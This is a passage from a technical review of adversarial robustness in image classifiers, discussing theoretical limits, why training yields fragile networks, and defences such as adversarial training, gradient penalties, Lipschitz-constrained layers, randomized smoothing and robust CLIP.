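Here U is the highest density of the class relative to images with uniformly random pixels. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, U is 1, and the formula implies that a perturbation of length 0.5, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, is enough for at least 93% of its images.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator turns d normally distributed random numbers into an image, and that a change to those numbers moves the image by at most L times as much. If no class contains more than half of the images, at least 83% of them lie within 2L of an image with a different label. After a suitable rescaling, the images have a typical length of about √d. With L = 1, the distance 2L is 20% of that length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. This percentage depends on d, the number of ways in which the images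 can vary, and not on the number of pixels.

### Do photographs meet the conditions?

These guarantees are strong only if the data spread out in very many directions. Shafahi and colleagues also assume that the classifier assigns a class to every possible image. Their theorem would not apply to a classifier that could answer "I don't know", although an attacker could then alter images to produce that answer.

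Photographs don't seem to be spread out enough for the formula to be useful for small perturbations. Suppose every pixel in a class's images stays within one half of its range, which is a much weaker restriction than requiring the images to show a cat. U is then at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing for perturbations shorter than about 18.4. For comparison, two images of random noise are about 22.6 apart. The generator theorem is also weak here, because a class of CIFAR-10 photographs has an estimated 10 to 20 dimensions, and even at 20 the bound is 2/√20, or 45% of an image's length.

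The choice of norm also matters. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this isn't a failure of their proof. For example, if a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5, an attacker with that budget can change its answer for only about 6% of random images.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set of errors as far as possible from typical MNIST digits. They placed a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, whereas an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So no argument based on the error rate alone can show that digits must be as vulnerable as they are. The distance also depends heavily on the boundary's direction.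 When they placed the boundary across a direction with little variation, only 0.01% of the digits lay beyond it, but the average distance was 0.084, which is an example of the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described.

For colour images, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. The table gives the size of the perturbation that changes the label of a quarter of the images, as a share of the typical image length. In the middle column, the generator must also be able to produce the altered image.

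| CIFAR-10 classifier | Staying among generated images | Any change to the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum for any classifier | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The standard network's robustness is 500 times below the maximum, and the adversarially trained network's is 50 times below. The real limit may be lower than 0.10, because Fawzi and colleagues think their smoothness estimate is conservative. They also measured changes to the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. That comparison does not depend on smoothness, and in it the networks came within a factor of about four to six of the maximum.

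The gap between the two columns is harder to blame on geometry. Fawzi and colleagues prove that any classifier can be rebuilt so that its robustness to arbitrary changes is at least half its robustness among generated images. The new classifier finds the generated image closest to its input and returns the old classifier's label for that. For the standard Wide ResNet, this would raise 0.0002 to at least 0.0029 without changing a single label on the generated images. Most of that network's weakness to arbitrary changes is therefore avoidable, at least on images from this generator. (Finding the closest generated image may be expensive.)

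Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical copies. They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured in ℓ2, grows in proportion to the image's side length, so the tolerable change per pixel stays the same. But standard networks became far more vulnerable on larger digits, while adversarially trained ones followed the theoretical pattern. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw much the same with enlarged photographs.

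Dimension doesn't explain the difference between datasets either. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 pixels per side have 3,136 values, slightly more than the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 photograph, but CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, which may lower the robustness any classifier can reach. Part of the vulnerability on complex images could therefore be unavoidable, but nobody knows the density of real photographs well enough to say how much.

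### How training can choose a fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) describes a setting where robust networks exist but training does not find them. In 3,072 dimensions, its simplest example has 3,072 training "images", half labeled +1 and half labeled −1. Image i is √3072 (about 55.4) at position i and zero elsewhere. We can compare two networks on this data, each with one hidden ReLU unit per image. The output adds the units for the +1 images and subtracts the units for the −1 images.

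In the robust network, unit j divides the value at position j by 27.7, subtracts 1, and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 for its own image. For any other image, the ReLU's input is −1, so the unit outputs zero until a perturbation raises position j by more than 27.7. No perturbation shorter than 27.7 can flip a label.

In the fragile network, unit j divides the value at position j by 55.4 and subtracts nothing. It gives the same outputs on all the training images, but the other 3,071 units are at zero, where any increase activates them. Suppose an image has label +1, and the 1,536 positions that belong to the −1 images are each raised by 0.072. Each of those units then contributes 0.0013, and together they lower the output by 2, from +1 to −1. This perturbation has a length of only 2.83.

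Standard training leans towards the fragile kind. Once a network with a logistic loss classifies every training image correctly, further training increases the scores relative to the overall size of the weights. Earlier theorems show that the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image,

where θ is the list of all weights and constants. In the example, the squares add up to 6,148 for the robust network and 3,073 for the fragile one. Maximising a margin sounds like a recipe for robustness, but training maximises the margin relative to the size of the weights, and this can conflict with the distance to the boundary in pixels.

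The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained in infinitesimally small steps on m nearly perpendicular images of length √d. If both classes have a fair share of the images, a single perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) changes the network's prediction for every training image when it is added to the images in one class and subtracted from those in the other. A robust network with m hidden units exists, and fooling it takes a perturbation of length on the order of √d. The smaller perturbation is a multiple of the sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label. It doesn't depend on the starting weights, so it works against every such network trained on those images. This could be one reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

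Vardi and colleagues prove this only for training images, and mostly when there are fewer images than dimensions. In their experiments, it also held for up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, where d is the number of dimensions. One short perturbation flipped the classification of every point on the margin, and these points made up at least 92% of the data. The result shows that training can cause the problem, but it doesn't show that training does so in image classifiers, because photographs are neither nearly perpendicular nor randomly labelled, and modern networks have far more than two layers.

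*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies data with more structure, in which each class consists of several clusters with perpendicular centres. It proves that gradient descent makes each hidden unit respond to an average of the cluster centres instead of telling the clusters apart. A perturbation against that average weakens the evidence for the whole class. The paper reports that more detailed supervision can make the network more robust. For a class of pets, that might mean labelling cats and dogs separately.

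The concentric spheres experiments, usually cited as evidence that geometry causes the sensitivity, also show that training can produce it. Gilmer and colleagues took a network whose hidden units square their inputs and started it from weights that separated the spheres perfectly. Training it on a million points lowered the average loss further, but adversarial examples had appeared after 1,000 steps. The same kind of network learned a perfect boundary when trained on an unlimited supply of new points.

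Networks with random weights are already sensitive to small input changes, as Daniely and Mehalel proved for convolutional ones, so training is not the only source of the sensitivity. Standard training may preserve it in some directions and increase it in others.

### Human vision as an existence proof

People can still recognise a dog in an adversarial photograph, which suggests that a robust classifier for photographs is possible. Fawzi and colleagues prove a theorem that tightly limits the robustness of every classifier, including a person, if photographs come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. They reason that if people really are robust, photographs can't come from such a generator, and the theorem doesn't tightly limit how robust machines can be.

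The evidence that people are robust is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody can compute the input gradient of a person's visual system and use it to search for the strongest attack. Researchers usually test people on images designed to fool a network instead. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* includes the cautious claim that, at the least, perturbations that fool networks don't fool humans. Fawzi and colleagues also note that many researchers assume human robustness, and they cite a work that questions it.

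Comparisons between people and classifiers also depend on viewing conditions. People normally look at a picture for as long as they like and move their eyes across it, whereas a standard classifier processes it once. Someone who sees a picture for a fraction of a second would be a fairer comparison, and might well be easier to fool. Human vision makes it hard to believe that every classifier must fail on the perturbations that fool today's networks, but it provides little evidence about whether a person could withstand an attack designed for people.

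### Does robustness need a larger network?

Even if a robust classifier exists, a given network may be too small to represent it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least

√(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

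The proof uses concentration of measure again. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same output for most random images, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

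CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with 11 million parameters, that is 14 times the parameter count, and the bound on the slope is √14, or about 3.7, up to constants. The theorem scales inputs to a length of about 1 and labels to between −1 and 1. At a slope of 3.7, moving an output from 1 to 0 takes a perturbation 27% as long as the image. For a CIFAR-10 image of length 28, that is about 7.5, or 15 times the usual ℓ2 budget. So the law doesn't by itself force imperceptible adversarial examples on a network of this size, unless the hidden constants are large.

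It also rests on several assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, meaning that the image doesn't fully determine the label, and the network fits them more closely than the noise allows for new images. Without noise, a small smooth network might fit everything.
- The images come from a distribution with strong concentration of measure, or from a mixture of such distributions.
- The outputs change smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.

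CIFAR-10 labels contain little obvious noise. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest counting the hard part of the task as noise, measured by the error rate of good standard networks. Nakkiran's network lost its robustness while fitting wrong labels, as the law would suggest. The law does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

The right value of d is also uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds when d is the number of dimensions in which images really vary. If d is 20 instead of 3,072, the bound for CIFAR-10 drops to 0.3, which is no real constraint. In estimates they call highly speculative, they use this definition of d to predict that a robust network for MNIST needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments on MNIST by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.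 For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

The law is much weaker without the concentration assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d) for arbitrary bounded data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3072), or about 1.004.

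Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new images, a question More and colleagues also address. They show that a smooth function that fits noisy labels too well must have a gap between its robust loss on training and test data, since its test loss can't fall below the noise. But their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant remains of order n^(1/d) when they consider all functions together. It depends on the perturbation size only when they consider just the functions with small loss.

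A large network is also not guaranteed to be robust. Vardi and colleagues varied the width of their networks from 100 to 8,000 units, with as many training points as dimensions. Their data meet the law's conditions, with random labels and points spread evenly over a sphere. Once the width exceeds the number of points, the network has more than nd parameters, so size no longer rules out a smooth fit. Yet with standard training, the perturbation needed to flip the labels stayed almost the same at every width.

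### Where the explanations make different predictions

The table shows what to expect under each account when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. Many entries are inferences from the arguments, not published predictions.

| Account | More pixels, same content | Different data | Different training rule | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry forces it | Same limit per pixel | More varied classes lower the limit | Helps only up to the limit | Helps only up to the limit |
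| Tiny pixel effects add up | Worse after standard training | Matters only through the weights | Helps if it shrinks the input gradient | Little effect |
| Faint predictive patterns | No change | Removing the patterns helps | Helps if it penalises fragile patterns | Little effect |
| High-dimensional class regions | Worse if the regions gain dimensions | Helps if the regions shrink | Helps if the regions shrink | Helps only if the regions shrink |
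| Training prefers fragile solutions | No change after very long training | Finer labels help | Helps if it changes the preference | No effect |
| Too few parameters | No change if the images vary in the same ways | More noisy images need more parameters | Stopping before fitting noise helps | Makes robustness possible |

Researchers have tested the first column most directly, and the results for enlarged digits and photographs fit the linear explanation best. These results are also evidence against the theorem of Vardi and colleagues as a full account, because the final weights in that theorem are combinations of training images and would give identical pixels equal weight. Practical training probably stops long before the random differences between the starting weights become negligible.

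Tests that vary the data are less decisive. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are easier to fool than networks trained on MNIST images of the same size. This fits a geometric limit, but photographs may also contain more faint patterns than digits do. When Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training images, an ordinary network became more robust, as the faint-pattern account predicts. Schmidt and colleagues show that robust learning can need far more labelled data than standard learning, even in simple models, so a shortage of images could be mistaken for a geometric limit.

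Adversarial training makes networks more robust, so standard networks are not already at the limit. But any account in which training can change the weights, patterns or regions predicts this improvement, so it doesn't help choose between those accounts. Bubeck and Sellke cite several experiments in which larger networks were much more robust, whereas Vardi and colleagues found that width made no difference. These results can both hold if size helps only when the training rule rewards robustness.

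To separate the two explanations, researchers could use images from a known generator, for which they can calculate or closely bound the best possible robustness. They could then vary the number of pixels, the number of ways the images differ, the share of wrong labels, the training rule and the network size one at a time. If geometry is the main cause, well-trained networks of every size should stop at the calculated limit, and the limit should fall as the images vary in more ways. If training is the main cause, standard networks of any size should stay far below the limit, and a better training rule should close the gap. Comparing versions of the images with and without a faint pattern that predicts the class would show how much of that gap comes from patterns in the data.

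## Ways to make the last layers move less

A perturbation changes the label when it shifts the representation far enough in a direction that closes the gap between two scores. A defence can therefore shrink the Jacobian, widen the margins, or both. The results of each defence also help test the explanations for the sensitivity, since removing its true cause should remove it.

### What adversarial training changes

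Adversarial training raises the loss when the network responds strongly to the perturbations that the attack finds, and the weights adjust to reduce that response. It does not explicitly limit the Jacobian. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the result on ImageNet by summing the absolute values of the entries in the loss's input gradient for each clean image. This sum is the initial rate at which an ℓ∞ attack can raise the loss. Swin-B and Swin-L in the table are transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them.

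| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Average gradient sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76.4% | 0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B | standard | 84.8% | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L | standard | 86.1% | 0% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 |

Adversarial training made the sums roughly 50 to 100 times smaller. Within a single network, the robust Swin-B, the sums were also smaller for images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack, averaging 11 compared with 76 for images that did not. High confidence, which can also flatten the loss, is unlikely to explain the smaller sums, because adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than standard ones, at least on CIFAR-10.

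Su and colleagues found that adversarial training brought the class centres of perturbed training images back to those of the clean ones at the penultimate layer. The class regions change too. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, samples from more robust networks divide their variation between coarse and fine detail more like photographs do, but they don't reproduce the regular pattern found in photographs.

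### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same design would achieve with standard training. *VanillaBench* provides this figure for all 186 robust networks that RobustBench listed on four tests.

| Test | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against a matched standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
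| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |

About half the matches are approximate because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact design. With only exact matches, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points and the other losses hardly change. Only two robust networks beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points.

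The second explanation predicts a loss of this kind, because a network that ignores faint patterns gives up useful evidence. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, many of them similar, so faint evidence may matter more there than on CIFAR-10. But a shortage of training images could also cause the loss. The best robust CIFAR-10 networks suggest that much of it is avoidable, since they reach almost 94% accuracy on clean images, while standard networks of related designs reach 95% to 96%. This comparison somewhat favors the robust networks, because they trained on hundreds of millions of extra synthetic images.

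### The cost in computation

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per update as standard training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a factor of 3.9 when training a Swin-B with a three-step attack.

Most of this computation goes into searching for harmful directions, and some of that search may be unnecessary. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a method that recomputes a small set of sensitive directions at each training step without differentiating with respect to the pixels. For inputs of 784 values, the set had seven dimensions. Removing those seven from the adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing seven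 random dimensions did almost nothing. So the Jacobian's singular values must be very unequal in these networks, which is when chosen perturbations far outperform random ones.

The method takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps, and 40-step adversarial training takes 8.7 times more. The method works for small ℓ2 budgets. At large budgets, multi-step adversarial training is substantially better, presumably because the most sensitive directions change farther from the original image.

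### How adversarial training scales

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more data and larger networks would solve the problem on CIFAR-10, where the best robust accuracy had stalled at about 71%. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images from generative models, so that a network rarely saw the same image twice. They then fitted the loss on perturbed test images with

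L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that remains when both are infinite. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

For a fixed amount of computation, the fit gives the best split between network size and data. When the synthetic images are good, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, with 100 times more computation calling for about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder's 267 million parameters were too many for its data. A network with 79 million parameters and the same training budget reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the previous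 record.

With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.7% on clean images. They trained a 94-layer Wide ResNet on 500 million samples, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original training set.

These results only partly support Bubeck and Sellke's claim that robustness needs larger networks, because a smaller network trained on more data did better than a larger one trained on less. They fit equally well with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning can require far more data than standard learning.

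Further scaling looks unpromising. With one of the better image generators, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61 after 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, several thousand times as many as the record run used. With unlimited computation the loss would still be 0.56, and perfect synthetic images would lower that only to 0.48. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This forecast extends the fitted curve far beyond the data, so the plateau's height is much less certain than the slow rate of improvement.

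### Attacks that change what people see

A limit below 100% could reflect a flaw in the method or in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had caused their best network to misclassify. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions, although the perturbations weren't designed to fool people.

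The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the attacked picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people correctly classified every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The match may be partly luck, since the plateau is a long extrapolation and the human figure relies on the judgements of three researchers.

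So a perturbation of size 8/255 can be visible. Perturbations of that size that fool a standard network look like faint noise, while some of those that fool a very robust network add visible parts of another class. The second explanation predicts this difference, because once a network stops using faint patterns, an attacker has to alter visible ones to fool it. But people could still recognise the other 1,902 images, so the network genuinely fails on nearly a fifth of the test set.

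### The highest robust accuracies

MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network that removes small variations of the activations around their average. It has the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack in *VanillaBench*, 75.3% at 8/255, and its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%. The comparison includes no CIFAR-10 networks from after 2024.

There is reason to doubt MeanSparse's gain of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench first recorded 44.8% robust accuracy for a MeanSparse network, but an attack adapted to the operation MeanSparse adds cut this to 42.3%, slightly below the 42.7% of the original network. The CIFAR-10 version has the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy as the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, so its gain could disappear in the same way, and their 73.7% is the safer figure.

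| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wide ResNet, 94 layers | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 75.2% | 42.7% | strongest known |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.5% | 59.6% | AutoAttack |

The ImageNet row comes from the 2024 measurements of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Its budget is half that of the other two rows, so its result doesn't mean that ImageNet is easier to defend than CIFAR-100.

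### Penalising the input gradient

If a steep loss makes a network vulnerable, training could penalise the slope directly instead of searching for attacks. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image x. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about ⟨g, δ⟩, so under an ℓ∞ budget of ε the loss can increase by at most ε‖g‖₁ to first order. This matches the earlier result for a single linear unit, where the largest change was ε‖w‖₁.

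Substituting this for the inner maximum of adversarial training gives a new objective,

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁ ],

which uses only clean images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the training method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which averages the losses on clean and FGSM images. To first order, it is the same as a penalty of half this size. For an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is the ordinary length of g.

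In the two-pixel network, the approximation roughly holds at ε = 0.01 but fails at ε = 0.1. At the image (1, 1), the gradient of the loss is about (0.042, −0.057), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 0.099. For ε = 0.01, the predicted rise in the loss is 0.0010 and the true rise is 0.0012. For ε = 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.0099, but the true rise is 0.124, more than twelve times as much. The loss is nearly flat at (1, 1) because the network is very confident there, and it steepens as the margin shrinks, so a penalty computed at the clean image misses most of the rise at ε = 0.1.

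### From small networks to ImageNet

Drucker and Le Cun proposed the penalty in 1992, before adversarial examples were discovered, as a way to improve accuracy on new data. They called the method double backpropagation. Lowering the penalty requires the derivative of a gradient, so the computer has to run backpropagation a second time.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested penalising the squared ℓ2 length of the input gradient as a defence on small convolutional networks trained on digits, house numbers and printed letters. The penalised networks withstood FGSM images made to fool other networks, and they generally did better than adversarially trained networks at large perturbations. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used the penalised networks' own gradients. On the house numbers, combining the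 penalty with adversarial training worked better than either alone.

Perturbations computed on the penalised networks fooled all the other networks about equally well, and many also made people misread the digit. Like the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, these results suggest that a network with small gradients relies more on visible patterns.

The penalty was not competitive on ImageNet for years, until Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied it to a Swin-B that had already been through standard training. They used the ℓ1 penalty derived above, with ε set to 4/255 and separate weights for the loss and the penalty.

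| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Network passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 5 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 8 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 63% of the computation, and without training on attacked images. The difference between the two methods grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected if the penalty captures only the first-order part of an attack. Adversarial training with a smaller budget might have done better in the first two columns. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by another 1.5 points.

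Earlier attempts to train with a gradient penalty may have failed because of the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU, a similar function without the sharp corner at zero. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU network reached 16.9% accuracy on clean images and 6.8% under attack, while the GeLU network reached 60.3% and 30.0%. Under adversarial training, the same replacement raised robust accuracy by only one point, from 31.6% to 32.6%.

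They attribute the difference to the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, which mean that following the penalty's slope is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty. The choice of optimiser also mattered. Too high an initial learning rate made training collapse even in smooth networks.

This strongly supports the first explanation, or at least its claim that the slope at the clean image matters most. If attacks mainly exploited distant, irregular parts of the loss, flattening the loss at the images would have helped much less. But the result doesn't show why standard training makes the slope steep, because a penalty on g suppresses sensitivity to both faint predictive patterns and useless ones.

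### Changing the gradient's direction

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared where in the image the gradients were largest. In a standard Swin-B, they tended to be largest in flat areas such as sky or wall, and the correlation between the logarithms of gradient size and local contrast was about −0.45. In the two robust networks, the gradients tended to be largest along the edges of objects, and the correlation was about +0.56.

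To test whether this difference is a cause or a by-product of robustness, the researchers trained a network so that the gradients of its class scores pointed towards a map of the image's edges. Nothing in the objective limited the length of those gradients. The network reached 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, over 60% of what adversarial training achieved, with 76.8% on clean images. So robustness depends on where a network is sensitive as well as how sensitive it is. That fits the second explanation, since a faint pattern spread over a flat background is a plausible non-robust feature and the outline of a dog is not. As a defence, though, edge training is worse than adversarial training, because it lost about as much clean accuracy and gained far less robustness.

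*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) trains a network so that the loss gradient at each of several layers points in the same direction as that layer's activations. At the input, the gradient is then parallel to the image, so a perturbation at right angles to the image has no first-order effect on the loss. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained this way outperformed an adversarially trained one by up to 15.2% under one version of the PGD attack.

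The argument is incomplete because an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can raise the loss at a rate of ‖g‖ whatever direction g points in. Alignment therefore protects the network only if moving along the image itself, which mostly changes its contrast, is harmless. The alignment also carried over poorly to new images. In a network that aligned only the first layer, the cosine was 0.94 on training images and 0.47 on test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar gap in gradient size between training and test images. The attacks covered only test images that every compared network had classified correctly, so the scores are hard to compare with those on RobustBench.

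### Networks that cannot stretch their input

Adversarial training and gradient penalties make large shifts rarer but don't rule them out. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning it never increases the distance between two inputs, then so does the whole network, and a perturbation of length 0.1 can't move the representation by more than 0.1.

A simple way to keep a layer from stretching its input is to divide its weight matrix by the matrix's operator norm after every update. The first matrix of the two-pixel network, W₁, stretches the direction (1, −1) by 5 and leaves (1, 1) at its original length. Dividing W₁ by 5 leaves (1, −1) at its original length but shrinks (1, 1) to a fifth. Ten such layers in a row would shrink (1, 1) by a factor of about ten million, and most of the information in that direction would be lost.

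Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and preserve its length. ReLU is a problem because it discards negative values, which can shorten the vector. Sorting the activations in pairs is a non-linear alternative that leaves the length unchanged. Connections that skip layers can double the length when they add a layer's output to its input. Averaging the two avoids this.

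The constraint has to apply during training. If we divide both matrices of the finished two-pixel network by their norms, its representation of (1, 1) shrinks from (0, 2) to (0, 0.28). The margin shrinks in proportion, so the guaranteed radius stays at 0.17. If we instead make both matrices orthogonal by setting their stretching factors to 1, W₁ becomes the identity matrix and W₂ a rotation by 45 degrees. The representation is then (0, 1.41), the margin is 4.24, and the guaranteed radius is 4.24/5 = 0.85. A perturbation of that length produces a tie, so the guarantee is exact for this image.

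The general calculation, called a certificate, follows from the margin condition. Suppose the representation has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the image has a margin of 0.5 over the runner-up. If the two classes' weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, then ‖w_a − w_b‖ = √2. The label can't change to the runner-up unless

‖δ‖ ≥ 0.5 / (1 × √2) = 0.354,

which is about 90/255. Repeating the calculation for every other class and taking the smallest result gives the certified radius of the image. To certify the common ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the margin would have to be at least 0.71.

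Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, so no future attack within that budget can push the network's accuracy on those test images below it.

An ℓ2 certificate guarantees little robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 1.6/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.354. Certifying the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 this way would require a margin of 2.46, which is hard to obtain when the representation can't change by more than the input does.

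A network with a limited slope can, in principle, still fit its training images. For two classes a and b, one function that does this is half the difference between an image's distance to the nearest training image of b and its distance to the nearest training image of a. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and its sign gives the correct class for every training image. But it recognises new photographs poorly because it compares them pixel by pixel. The hard part is finding a function that is both flat and accurate on new images. This fits the view that robust solutions are hard to find through training better than the view that none exist. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a robust solution may also need many more parameters than an ordinary fit.

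### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives certificates without limiting any layer. The classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, would receive the winning class, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

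σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.354 requires p to be about 92%. The worst case in their proof is a flat boundary, as it was in the theorems about normally distributed data.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% for ℓ2 perturbations shorter than 0.5. The guarantee depends on the probability that the network chooses the returned class for a noisy copy. This probability is estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and certifying one prediction can take thousands of passes through the network.

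Smoothing makes the vote robust, but it doesn't make the representation of any single image more stable, and the underlying network can be as sensitive as before. Sutton and colleagues trained their networks with noise but classified each image in a single pass, which is why smoothing can succeed where their method did not.

### Holding an encoder's representation in place

General image encoders have no fixed classes, so adversarial training has no label to preserve. They also tolerate only small shifts in the embedding. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that in CLIP, the similarity between a photograph and a vague caption is about 0.3, barely above the 0.25 for white noise. Rotating the embedding by 3 degrees in the right direction would remove that difference.

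The remedy is to train the encoder to keep its embedding in place. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robust CLIP* by starting from the original encoder φ₀ and fine-tuning a copy φ to solve

min over φ of E[ max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ].

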